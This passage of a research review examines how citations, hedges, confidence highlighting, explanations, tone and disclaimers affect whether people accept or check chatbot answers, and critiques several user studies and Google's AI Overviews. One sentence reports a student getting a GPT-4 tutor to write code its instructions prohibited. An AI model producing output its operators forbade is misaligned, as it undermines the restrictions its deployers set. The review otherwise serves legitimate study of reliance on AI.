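People adopted fewer answers when the citation was unrelated, and fewer still when there was also a hedge. But each percentage comes from 60 decisions, so the drop from 63.3% to 60.0% when an unhedged answer had an unrelated citation is only two decisions. The hedge reduced adoption by four decisions when the citation was relevant and by six when it was unrelated. Differences this small are weak evidence, particularly from six people.

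The effect on checking was much larger. Participants opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. When they opened it, they adopted 58% of answers with a supporting source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. This suggests that people are less likely to accept an answer with a bad citation once they have seen the cited page, at least in a laboratory where opening it is the only way to check.

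If these figures are simple percentages of all decisions, participants who didn't open the source must have adopted about 99% of answers with unrelated citations but only 62% of those with supporting ones. They had no obvious way to tell the two apart without opening the source, so something in the data or the way the researchers averaged it probably needs explaining.

Rejecting an answer because its citation was unrelated may not have helped these participants. The researchers say they balanced right and wrong answers across the conditions, and if they did, an answer with an unrelated citation was as likely to be right as any other. They did not report adoption separately for right and wrong answers, so the study can't show whether checking citations improved anyone's decisions.

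In the much larger medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedges did not reliably increase the use of links, perhaps because participants could also use a search engine.

### Why highlighting helped car buyers but lowered trust here

Highlighting seems to have had opposite effects in two experiments. In Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, about twice as many car buyers chose correctly on the error task when low-confidence figures appeared in red. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting made people trust answers less and spend less time on them.

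Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether it signals high or low confidence. Their own figures suggest that almost all of the drop came from answers with only orange marks, which signalled low confidence. Trust was 0.338 points lower for these answers than for answers with both colours. If *x* is the effect of both colours together and each version appeared on about half of the answers, then the average effect is

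*x* − 0.338 ÷ 2 = −0.157, so *x* is about +0.01.

Orange marks alone lowered trust by about a third of a point, and orange and green together had almost no effect. No group saw only green marks, so the experiment can't show how people react to signs of high confidence alone.

The researchers placed the marks by hand, not from the model's confidence. They marked statements green if they had a valid reference and orange if there was conflicting evidence online. They told participants that orange meant Google had found content that was likely to differ from the statement, or no relevant content. Trusting an answer less after learning this seems sensible and isn't evidence that highlighting failed.

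The experiments differ most in what the researchers measured. The car task had a correct answer and a planted error, so the researchers could count how many people avoided the mistake. Li and Aral measured trust, mostly in answers to questions such as whether immigration takes jobs from citizens or creates them. Such questions have no agreed answer, so it is impossible to tell whether a lower trust rating was an improvement.

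Highlighting lowered trust in the two answers with accidental errors, on inflation and vaccines, as a good warning should. But it also lowered trust in the answers about taxes, healthcare and climate change. The researchers did not set out to compare accurate answers with inaccurate ones, so these results don't establish whether highlighting is a good warning.

Li and Aral's participants could also do much less with the information than the car buyers could. The highlighted answers had no links and participants couldn't ask a follow-up question, so they could respond to a doubtful statement only by lowering their rating. This may be why they spent less time on highlighted answers.

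The ratings in the two experiments are more alike than the headline results. Car buyers rated the tool as slightly less reliable when it showed only red marks than when it showed no colours or both colours. These differences could be due to chance, but they follow the same pattern as Li and Aral's trust scores. If Spatharioti and colleagues had collected only ratings, highlighting would have looked useless or slightly harmful in their experiment too.

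Aral and colleagues now recommend confidence highlighting, although two of them had earlier found that it lowered trust. They cite the car-buying study as evidence that highlighting reduces overreliance "without sacrificing speed". The claim about overreliance is fair for the error task, but the claim about speed isn't, because the colours made people slower on that task.

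## Whether access to sources helps people catch wrong answers

Even invented citations can make people trust an answer more, but a link to a good page also lets people find out that the answer is wrong. In an August 2024 experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had such links. They still accepted nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers, and most participants never opened a link. Studies from 2026 suggest that whether someone checks depends much more on the person than on the answer.

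### Sixteen people and ChatGPT

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT in June 2024. Several of these researchers also ran the medical hedging experiment. Each participant had a general knowledge question, a health or legal question and a mathematics problem. They could ask follow-up questions and open any links ChatGPT gave them, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

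ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of 48 cases and wrong in 13, and in one case it didn't answer. People ended up agreeing with 33 of the 34 right answers and 9 of the 13 wrong ones. They then saw examples of useful prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong, and repeated the tasks. Their final answer changed in only 3 of 47 cases.

Sources helped some people catch ChatGPT's mistakes. One problem involved placing a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the amount on each square after that. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. Participant P2 accepted its answer at first, then noticed the mistake after checking the sources. Over both rounds, people gave the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases. In another 4 cases, they checked sources and still agreed with a wrong answer.

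Participants also said that detailed explanations made them more willing to rely on ChatGPT and contradictions made them less willing. The researchers then tested the effects of explanations, sources and contradictions on a larger group.

### Explanations compared with sources

The experiment had 308 participants in the United States, and the researchers registered its design and analysis in advance. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

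For each question, participants saw one prepared answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. The answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links, and each participant saw all eight combinations once. The explanations gave supporting details, which ChatGPT wrote when the researchers asked it to justify either the right answer or the wrong one. The links came from Perplexity, and the researchers found that the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Participants could open the links but were again asked not to search for themselves.

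| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

When Theta gave only a "yes" or "no" sentence, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, probably because the researchers picked questions whose right answers seem implausible. The changes between rows therefore mean more than the percentages.

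Averaged over answers with and without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 points and of wrong answers by about 7. They made Theta more persuasive but did little to help people tell when it was wrong. Averaged over answers with and without explanations, sources raised acceptance of right answers by about 4 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by about 8. By a rough calculation, the increase for right answers could be due to chance, but the decrease for wrong ones is unlikely to be.

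Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. The links may therefore have made some people who accepted a wrong answer believe it more firmly.

Kim and colleagues point out that sources alone were best for catching wrong answers, while sources with an explanation were best for accepting right ones. Which of them leads to more correct decisions depends on how accurate the system is. If *p* is the share of its answers that are right, then the percentage of correct decisions is

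sources alone: 73.4*p* + 31.8(1 − *p*)

sources and explanation: 79.9*p* + 23.1(1 − *p*).

These are equal when *p* is about 0.57. If a system is right more often than that, removing the explanation would do more harm than good. With a system that is right 90% of the time, people would make about 69% correct decisions with sources alone, 72% with an explanation alone and 74% with both. These estimates assume people would react to a much better system as they did to Theta, which was right only half the time. But they suggest that a developer of an accurate system should add links to explained answers and keep the explanations.

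### Whether people had to open the links

Participants opened at least one link in about 26% of the cases where they had any. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened one and 45 did so every time. Their accuracy differed as follows:

| Links | Final answer correct when Theta was right | Final answer correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None provided | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Provided but not opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
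| At least one opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

The simplest interpretation is that people opened a page, saw that it contradicted Theta and changed their minds. In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with its sources. When Theta's answer had no explanation, links added about half a minute to the time people spent on a wrong answer and about 11 seconds to the time they spent on a right one. We would expect this difference if some people were trying to resolve a conflict.

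As in the study by Ding and colleagues, though, participants chose when to check, so this isn't a fair test of whether opening a link helps. Those who opened links may simply have been more careful.

People who had links but didn't open them were slightly more accurate than people without links, though this difference could be due to chance. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that sources may have helped more through their credibility than through what the pages contained, since so few people opened them. But a reputable web address should make a wrong answer more believable, so credibility doesn't explain why people with links accepted fewer wrong answers.

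Among people who opened a source, 63% still gave the wrong answer when Theta was wrong. The Brazil question shows how this could happen. In one version, two of the three links led to pages about Brazil and one to a page about South America, judging by their addresses. To check the answer, a reader has to divide Brazil's population (213 million) by South America's (440 million), which gives about 48%, well below two-thirds. Someone who opened only a page about Brazil would probably have found a correct figure and still not known whether Theta was right.

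### Answers that contradict themselves

Some wrong answers contained enough information to expose the mistake. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil said "yes", then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way, and none of the explanations for right answers did.

People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. ChatGPT produced the contradictions itself when defending false claims, so the comparison depends on three questions that may have been easier for other reasons. Kim and colleagues also say that people relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations than on those with no explanation, but that difference (70% against 73%) could easily be due to chance.

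A contradiction is much easier to check than a link because the reader doesn't have to leave the page. The researchers suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, which seems worthwhile given that most people accepted the contradictory answers. Such software wouldn't catch a mistake that is consistent with the rest of the answer, such as the wrong cargo figure for the Toyota 4Runner.

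### When people can search the whole web

Participants in the Theta experiment could check an answer only by opening its links. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people more ways to check. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, which gave three right answers and three wrong ones. They could question the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

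Most participants either always checked or never did. Of these, 82 visited at least one page that wasn't an AI tool on every one of the six questions, and 63 never visited such a page. This doesn't match their own accounts, since 115 said they checked under certain conditions. Some of them may instead have varied their use of the experiment's chatbot or other chatbots.

People were about as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one. Checking mostly wrong answers would save time and catch more errors, but Yazan and colleagues found no sign that people could do this. People were somewhat more likely to visit ordinary web pages when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but that belief also led them to reject right answers.

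Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of whether people checked answers. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other pages and more likely to ask the same chatbot follow-up questions. The researchers measured trust after the task, although they describe this as the effect of prior trust. People who had just caught the chatbot in several mistakes would probably report less trust, so checking may explain some of the difference in trust.

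The chatbot's own links accounted for 1% of visits to pages that weren't AI tools, or roughly 20 out of 2,000. People who wanted to check an answer nearly always looked for a source themselves, although the search button probably made that unusually easy. Counting clicks on a system's citations can therefore badly underestimate how often users check its answers.

### Why searching didn't help

People who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. This seems to contradict the medical hedging experiment, where people who searched without AI did best, but the questions were very different. Yazan and colleagues wanted questions that current chatbots still get wrong, and found them where web sources conflict or where one word changes the answer. For each question, they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a search could easily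 seem to confirm it.

One question was which non-primate animals first showed that they recognised themselves in a mirror. The researchers' answer is bottlenose dolphins, based on a 2001 study. A 2006 study of Asian elephants became better known, and several websites say the elephants were first. A careful user could read two or three of these pages and become more confident in the wrong answer.

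In Yazan and colleagues' analysis, people who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but a participant who consulted more AI pages than usual on a particular question was no more likely to get it right. The people who used other AI tools may have been better at this kind of task to begin with. Their suggestion that users could check one AI tool with another therefore looks weak.

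Participants who were more familiar with terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they weren't detectably more likely to check. This knowledge may have helped them judge what they read. Designers who only try to increase checking could overlook how well users judge what they find.

The study probably overstates how much people check in everyday life. Participants had to install an extension that recorded their browsing, and most people who started the survey left when they learned this. Those who stayed knew the researchers were watching which pages they visited.

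### Tone and persona

Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's tone. Half of the participants saw neutral answers, while the others saw the same information with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" The warm tone didn't change how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong answer. The data are compatible with anything from almost no effect on those odds to nearly quadrupling them.

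The researchers emphasise that warmth increased agreement when the chatbot was wrong. But the estimated increase when it was right was nearly as large, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The more natural reading is that a warm tone makes people agree with the chatbot more, whether it is right or wrong. In this experiment's terms, that raises overreliance and lowers underreliance, much as explanations did for Theta.

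A different tone might still encourage people to open sources. In July 2025, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem tested this with 57 people from the European Union and the United Kingdom (*The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, 2026). Participants worked through a prepared conversation about coffee and heart health with a chatbot that was either friendly, with jokes and emojis, or scientific, with statistics and technical terms. One of the chatbot's three replies contained a factual error. Each reply linked to two pages with correct information, and participants earned a small bonus for each true-or-false question they answered correctly afterwards.

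Of the 57 participants, 38 didn't open any links. The persona alone had no significant effect on how many different links people opened, whether they agreed with the chatbot, or whether their answers were correct. People with the friendly chatbot did load the source pages more often, counting repeat visits, and Degachi and colleagues call persona design a promising way to encourage checking.

This result is weak. Four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each, so they account for at least two-fifths of all page loads in the experiment. The statistical method also assumes much less variation than these counts show, unless the other factors in the model explain most of the variation. If they don't, chance differences will look significant.

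The researchers also asked participants about their health literacy, meaning their ability to find, understand and use health information. People with low health literacy opened more links with the scientific chatbot, while people with high health literacy opened more with the friendly one. Perhaps people with low health literacy found the scientific wording confusing and opened the sources for help. But dividing 57 people by three levels of literacy and two personas leaves only about ten in each group, so the pattern should be tested in a larger study before it is used to design a health service.

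The participants' comments give simpler reasons for not checking. One was satisfied with the chatbot partly because it "pasted source links", but hadn't opened them. Another used chatbots "to get information in one place" and would go to Google if they wanted a list of websites, so for them, opening a source would defeat the purpose of asking a chatbot.

### Putting the evidence next to the answer

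One response is to show the evidence where people are already reading, as Warren and colleagues did in a fact-checking experiment with 208 crowd workers. Each person judged eight claims with help from an AI system that predicted whether each claim was true and gave a certainty score. Participants could click to reveal two evidence documents on the same screen. Some also saw an explanation of the prediction, some saw an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain, and the rest saw no explanation.

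The researchers first asked people to decide whether each claim was true, but in early trials people concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI system, so the researchers changed the task. In the final version, participants had five minutes to choose between using the system's prediction and doing more research.

Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, regardless of whether the prediction was right or the system was certain. They used the evidence less when they had an explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. Participants who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence.

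This is encouraging compared with how rarely people opened Theta's links. The two figures measure different things, though, because people can find evidence useful and still reach the wrong decision. Fact-checkers are also expected to examine evidence, whereas someone looking up a phone number usually just wants the number. The researchers removed the sources' names to keep familiar ones from influencing participants. Participants still tried to guess how reliable the sources were, so a search product that shows evidence should probably name its publisher too.

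### How often people question answers in practice

People are rarely asked to judge an answer outside of studies. Biswas and Lin analysed real conversations and found that users questioned or disputed 28.7% of checkable answers. The researchers distinguish *checking*, such as asking "What is your source?", from *challenging*, which means saying that the answer is wrong or proposing a different one. A user who asks for a source this way is relying on the same system that may have made the mistake.

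How often users questioned answers varied widely between conversations. In a tenth of conversations with at least five suitable exchanges, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. These sceptical conversations were more common when people asked for technical help (14.0%) than when they asked for help with writing (5.2%). This may be partly because code that doesn't run is an obvious sign that the answer was wrong.

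Users who had just challenged an answer were also more likely to challenge the next one. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation, about three-quarters of this repetition remained, so most of it reflects some conversations containing more disagreement throughout. This fits the finding by Yazan and colleagues that checking is mainly a habit of particular people, although some conversations might also contain more challenges because their answers were bad. The rest of the repetition could mean that catching one mistake makes people more alert.

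Features of an answer such as links, hedges and disclaimers predicted little about what the user would do next. Predictions based only on these features scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Users checked and challenged answers with a written-out web address more than other answers. Links may prompt people to look more closely, but sceptical users are also more likely to have asked for links.

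These figures depend on an AI model's classification of the replies. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but the researchers did not estimate how many such replies the model missed.

### What a source needs to correct a mistake

A source can correct a wrong answer only if someone opens it, the page has correct information about the claim, and the reader can tell that it contradicts the answer. The Theta experiment allows a rough estimate of how often sources prevent mistakes. Of 100 people given a wrong answer, about 80 would accept it if they had no sources. With sources, about 25 would open one. If opening a source explains the whole difference between 19.5% and 37.0% accuracy, about 4 of those 25 would avoid the mistake because they opened it. If all 100 opened a source and benefited equally, about 17 would avoid the mistake and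 63 would still be wrong.

Getting people to click on sources is therefore only part of the solution, even when the pages are good. A designer could save readers more work by quoting the relevant passage beside the claim, as the experts in the study by Venkit and colleagues wanted. For the Brazil question, the answer would show both population figures together, so readers wouldn't have to find them on separate pages.

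A quoted passage can't help if the page is wrong. If a system cited one of the websites crediting elephants with the first mirror test, the source would be relevant and support the claim, but a reader who checked it carefully would still be misled. Many participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues handled conflicting information by looking for agreement between sources. This is sensible when the sources are independent, but websites often repeat each other's mistakes.

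Readers also need to know what to look for. Another question asked which country has the most forest per person, and the chatbot wrongly answered French Guiana. A source could correctly report that French Guiana has more forest per person than anywhere else. To see that the answer is still wrong, the reader has to know that French Guiana is part of France and notice that the question asked for a country.

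## General warnings and statements of limitations

A reader has to suspect an answer before they can catch a mistake like the one about French Guiana. Most chatbots offer little help beyond a fixed disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". Łajewska and colleagues instead tested notices about the limitations of particular answers.

Disclaimers sometimes make people more careful, but there is little evidence that they help people reject wrong answers in particular. In the best experiment, a disclaimer improved people's judgement on a logic task but not reliably on an estimation task.

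### Why a fixed warning can't separate right answers from wrong ones

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. If all 100 carry the same disclaimer, it doesn't help readers tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. If the system instead attaches a limitation notice to 4 of the 10 wrong answers and, by mistake, to 5 of the 90 right ones, then 4 of the 9 answers with a notice are wrong (44%), compared with 6 of the 91 without one (7%).

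The general rule is

odds of an error, given the warning = odds of an error beforehand × (share of wrong answers with the warning ÷ share of right answers with it).

The ratio in brackets is 40% ÷ 5.6%, or about 7, for the notice and 100% ÷ 100%, or 1, for the disclaimer. The disclaimer therefore leaves the odds unchanged, however large or well written it is.

A disclaimer can still correct a mistaken belief about the whole system, such as that it is never wrong. But that correction makes people more suspicious of every answer, and in the earlier worked example of a general warning, this led to fewer correct decisions. A disclaimer can also prompt people to check answers, as random hedges seem to have done in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues.

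A fixed warning can help users judge particular answers if it names the kind that tends to be wrong. For example, someone who had read that a tool often confuses a car's cargo space with the seats up and with the seats down would know to check that figure. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of user studies, describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people caught more errors after reading where an AI system tended to fail. General warnings, however, had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods reviewed.

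### The same disclaimer on two tasks

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people online and gave each of them four problems. Two were hard logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The other two were photographs of jars, in which people had to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The advice was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and came in one of four versions:

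- *Ordinary advice:* a recommended answer with an explanation.
- *Disclaimer:* the same advice, followed by a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- *Highlighting:* the same advice, with words to which the model gave a low probability in red or pink.
- *Implied answer:* the reasoning without the final answer, which people had to work out for themselves.

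The results cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, since otherwise there was no decision to make. For the jars, "followed" means people moved more than halfway to the suggested number, and "good" advice was closer to the true number than their own estimate.

| Version | Logic: right advice followed | Logic: wrong advice followed | Jars: good advice followed | Jars: bad advice followed |
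|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer widened the gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice from 10 points to 27. It was the only version to significantly improve the researchers' main measure, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. Highlighting and implied answers made people follow less wrong advice, but probably less right advice too.

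This result is surprising because the disclaimer was the same every time, and there are reasons to doubt it. People followed right advice more often and wrong advice less often, but the first difference could easily be due to chance and the second is borderline. The researchers compared this ratio with ordinary advice 12 times, counting three definitions of "followed" for the jars, and only this comparison reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. People who saw the disclaimer also spent about as long on the advice as people who didn't, so they probably weren't checking it much more thoroughly. The researchers had also asked them not to use outside sources.

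In the jar task, the disclaimer mostly made people cautious. It cut the share of people who adopted the suggested number almost completely from 32% to 21% when the advice was bad, and from 47% to 39% when it was good. The second drop could be due to chance, but it is about what one would expect from a warning that applies equally to all advice.

None of the versions significantly changed how accurate people's final answers were. One reason is that the researchers counted switching from one wrong logic answer to another as overreliance, which doesn't affect accuracy. People got only 36% of the logic questions right on their own, so many of the mistakes that the disclaimer prevented may have been switches of this kind.

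The figures also show that the benefit of more caution depends on how often the advice is right when it differs from the person's own answer. Highlighting led to more correct decisions about whether to follow the advice than ordinary advice did only when the advice was right in less than about 56% of those cases. For implied answers, the limit was about 70%. The disclaimer did better than ordinary advice at any percentage, if its effect on the logic questions is real.

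Bo and colleagues also asked people how confident they were before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. With the disclaimer, however, people who followed wrong advice gained less confidence than people who followed right advice. Each person saw only four pieces of advice, and the researchers expect people would learn to ignore the disclaimer if they saw it every day.

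### Students with an unreliable tutor

*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier classroom experiment that tested nearly the same sentence with 199 computer science students in Canada. The students could use a GPT-4 tutor for a database assignment. For half of them, the researchers told the model to end each reply with a reminder of its limitations, such as "Remember to verify this information for your specific problem". Students answered the first question alone and could revise their answer after talking to the tutor.

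The tutor was bad at this question. Students' scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 after they used it, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point out of 7. Scores fell by 0.05 among students who saw disclaimers and by 0.14 among the others. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), so the researchers overstate the result when they write that disclaimers "improved learners' performance".

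Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show better judgement. Anything that makes students keep their first answers will protect their marks when the tutor is mostly misleading, but would lower their marks with a good tutor. The experiment had no good tutor for comparison. Students with disclaimers did write longer messages, averaging 26 words instead of 22, which might mean they explained their own thinking more.

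The same students also took part in a test of a broader kind of disclosure. Before using the tutor, some read its full instructions, some read a summary of its goals and restrictions, including that it would not give direct solutions, and the rest read an unrelated text. Those who read about the tutor expected it to be more helpful than the others did, but their opinion of it fell further after they used it. Both descriptions covered what the tutor was supposed to do but not how well it did it. One student reported getting the tutor to write code that its instructions prohibited.

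No student mentioned the disclaimers in their comments. They asked for citations, accuracy figures and a percentage confidence for each answer, all of which would help them identify answers to doubt.

### Harmful advice from a voice assistant

Disclaimers look more useful when they recommend a specific action. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (2021), by Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, reports an experiment from March and April 2020 in which 32 people read questions about medicines aloud to four simulated voice assistants. In one question, a person with asthma and a nut allergy who takes a blood thinner asks what to take for a headache. The assistant listed common painkillers, including aspirin, which can be dangerous with a blood thinner. All the advice came from real products and would have been harmful in the situation described.

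Half of the replies ended with a statement that the information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor". The assistants also repeated the question before answering, either correctly or in a garbled form based on real speech-recognition mistakes. After each reply, participants described what they would do.

| What people would do | Cases (of 128) |
|---|---|
| Follow the advice | 54 |
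| Look for more information | 43 |
| Contact a health professional | 23 |
| Do nothing | 8 |

People chose to contact a professional in 23 cases, 19 of them after a reply with a disclaimer. They did so after 30% of replies with a disclaimer and 6% of those without one, a large difference, given that the disclaimer was one short sentence. The researchers don't report how often people would have followed the harmful advice with and without it, so some of those who chose a doctor might otherwise have looked for more information. People were also only saying what they would do, and they may not always do it.

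Because all of the advice was harmful, the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer would also have sent people to a doctor unnecessarily. An unnecessary call is worth the trouble when the question is about combining medicines, but people would soon learn to ignore the suggestion if it also appeared when they asked about sore muscles.

More worryingly, people followed 52% of the harmful advice when the assistant had repeated their question correctly, compared with 33% when it had garbled it. A garbled repetition is a good reason to doubt that answer. But people seem to have taken a correct repetition as a sign that the answer was right, when it only shows that the assistant heard the question.

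Participants disagreed about the disclaimer. P31 liked it because "real companies always have a disclaimer", while P23 thought the company was protecting itself. Several participants expected to stop taking the warning seriously if they heard it every time.

### Whether disclaimers create overconfidence

P31's comment suggests that a disclaimer might make a system seem more trustworthy. *The Transparency Trap: How AI Disclaimers Create Overconfidence in High-Stakes Decisions* (Todkar, 2026) argues that this happens. In the study, 52 people gave 378 sets of ratings to short texts about finance, medicine and AI. The texts had no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top. People rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each text, how likely it was to be correct and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

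The study does not support its subtitle, which would require showing that people were more confident with a disclaimer than without one, and that their confidence was higher than the texts warranted. The paper reports average trust for all texts (3.94) and for each subject, but not separately for texts with and without a disclaimer. The texts were general guidance that the study did not classify as right or wrong, so it had no standard for judging whether anyone was overconfident.

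Another problem with the question about influence is that people who saw no disclaimer still reported being moderately influenced by one. They rated its influence at 3.12, compared with 3.23 for the small disclaimer, 3.40 for the bold one and 3.26 for the banner, so the question isn't measuring what it should. The differences between placements weren't significant. Among the texts about AI, the banner scored lowest, and Todkar suggests this is because people had learned to ignore banners. But its score of 3.11 was only 0.01 below the score for no disclaimer.

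The remaining evidence comes from written comments. One participant, P31, wrote that their confidence rose because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Some other people probably react this way, but a few comments can't establish that disclaimers raise trust on average, and larger studies don't suggest it. *Always Check Important Information!* found in three experiments on scientific texts that the type of disclaimer did not affect how people perceived the text.

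The style of an answer can also counteract its disclaimer. *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents* (Metzger, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compares the persuasive power of limitation disclaimers with that of an authoritative style. In the first of the experiments on scientific texts, people found a text less credible when it presented information evaluatively rather than neutrally, but whether they had read about AI's strengths or its limitations made no difference. Developers who want to reduce trust might therefore have more effect by changing how answers are written than by adding a disclaimer.

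### Longer and more specific warnings

A short disclaimer may fail because it doesn't explain what can go wrong. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much fuller warning with 500 American adults. One group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", under a simulated chatbot. The other four groups first read a series of cards. Each card described a risk, gave an example of a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. The cards covered either general risks of language models or risks specific to health, and two of these four groups also read about how the models work.

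Everyone then saw the same five conversations, with unedited answers from GPT-5.2. Average trust in AI for health information was 2.73 out of 5 among people who had read cards and 3.13 among those who had seen only the usual line. Health-specific cards lowered trust further than general ones. Explaining how the models work made no clear difference.

People who had read cards were no more confident than the others about deciding when to use a language model for health questions, averaging 3.85 out of 5 compared with 3.97. The researchers had predicted an increase, but someone who has just learned about several new risks may have good reason to feel less sure. The study didn't measure whether people made better decisions.

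The cards weakened people's preference for AI over ordinary search when the task was answering medical questions or helping someone live with a condition such as arthritis, but had no detectable effect for emotional companionship or advice on a healthy lifestyle. So a fixed warning can affect some uses more than others, although people can't use it to identify wrong answers within any of them. Whether people would benefit from switching to search depends on how good their search results are compared with the chatbot's answers.

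A product could hardly copy this procedure, because each card stayed on screen for at least five seconds and people had to rate its importance. That might be acceptable once, when someone opens an account, but not before every search. The experiment also had no group without a warning, so it can't show the effect of the usual one-line warning. In another experiment, by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students saw either "ChatGPT can make mistakes" or no warning. Blanchard and colleagues report that the warning did not change how far the students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

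### Where products put their warnings

ChatGPT and Gemini show a general warning at the bottom of the screen, as Zhou and colleagues describe. The warnings on health answers in Google's AI Overviews were harder to find, according to a 2026 Guardian investigation, which the Irish Examiner published as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. The first part of a health answer had no disclaimer. Users who clicked "Show more" could find one below the additional text, in a smaller and lighter font. It stated that the answer was "for informational purposes only" and that "AI responses may include mistakes", and told people to consult a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis.

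Google did not deny that the disclaimer was missing from the first view. A spokesperson said it was inaccurate to suggest that AI Overviews don't encourage people to seek professional advice, because the summaries themselves often mention medical attention "when appropriate". According to Search Engine Journal, Google gave a similar defence when the Guardian had earlier reported misleading health answers. It said that, as far as it could tell from incomplete screenshots, the answers linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice.

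Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wanted the disclaimer at the top, in text the same size as the answer. This seems reasonable for health questions. The disclaimer's wording resembles the sentence that sent people to a doctor in the voice assistant experiment, but those participants couldn't avoid hearing it. A person who reads only the first few lines of an AI Overview won't see the disclaimer. Moving it up would be a small change for Google, although people who search often would probably stop noticing it there too.

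Companies may also want disclaimers for legal protection, as P23 suspected. Blanchard and colleagues think this protection is limited. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

Google's other method, recommending medical attention within the summary when appropriate, could be more useful than a disclaimer, wherever the disclaimer is placed. If the recommendation appears mainly on answers that would be risky to act on, it works as a limitation notice and gives people a reason to treat those answers differently, but if it appears on nearly every health answer, it is another disclaimer. An outside researcher could test this by collecting a few hundred health answers, asking doctors which would be dangerous to follow without seeing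 a doctor, and comparing how often the recommendation appears on those answers and on the rest.

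## Google's AI Overviews: what is cited and what users open

Most AI Overviews include a disclaimer and links that readers can use to check the answer. Recent studies suggest that the cited pages support most of the text (estimates range from 57% to 89%) and that very few people open those pages.

### What an AI Overview shows

An AI Overview has links in the answer, and on desktop a card beside it generally shows two or three of the cited sites. According to Popular Science, the fine print is "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses."

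Some overviews have no links. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) and received 3,481 overviews, of which 327 had no citations. Citations were missing for 17.6% of the questions where a poor answer could do the most harm, compared with 6.4% of the low-risk ones. The questions whose overviews had no citations were also longer, averaging 74 words compared with 41 for the others, which may explain some of the difference.

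Google may be making the links less visible. In late October 2026, Brodie Clark, who tracks changes to Google's results pages, posted screenshots of AI Overviews without the source card. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Dropping Citations Cards From AI Overviews*, could not reproduce this after more than a day of trying, but noticed that the card sometimes loaded late, so its absence may have been a bug.

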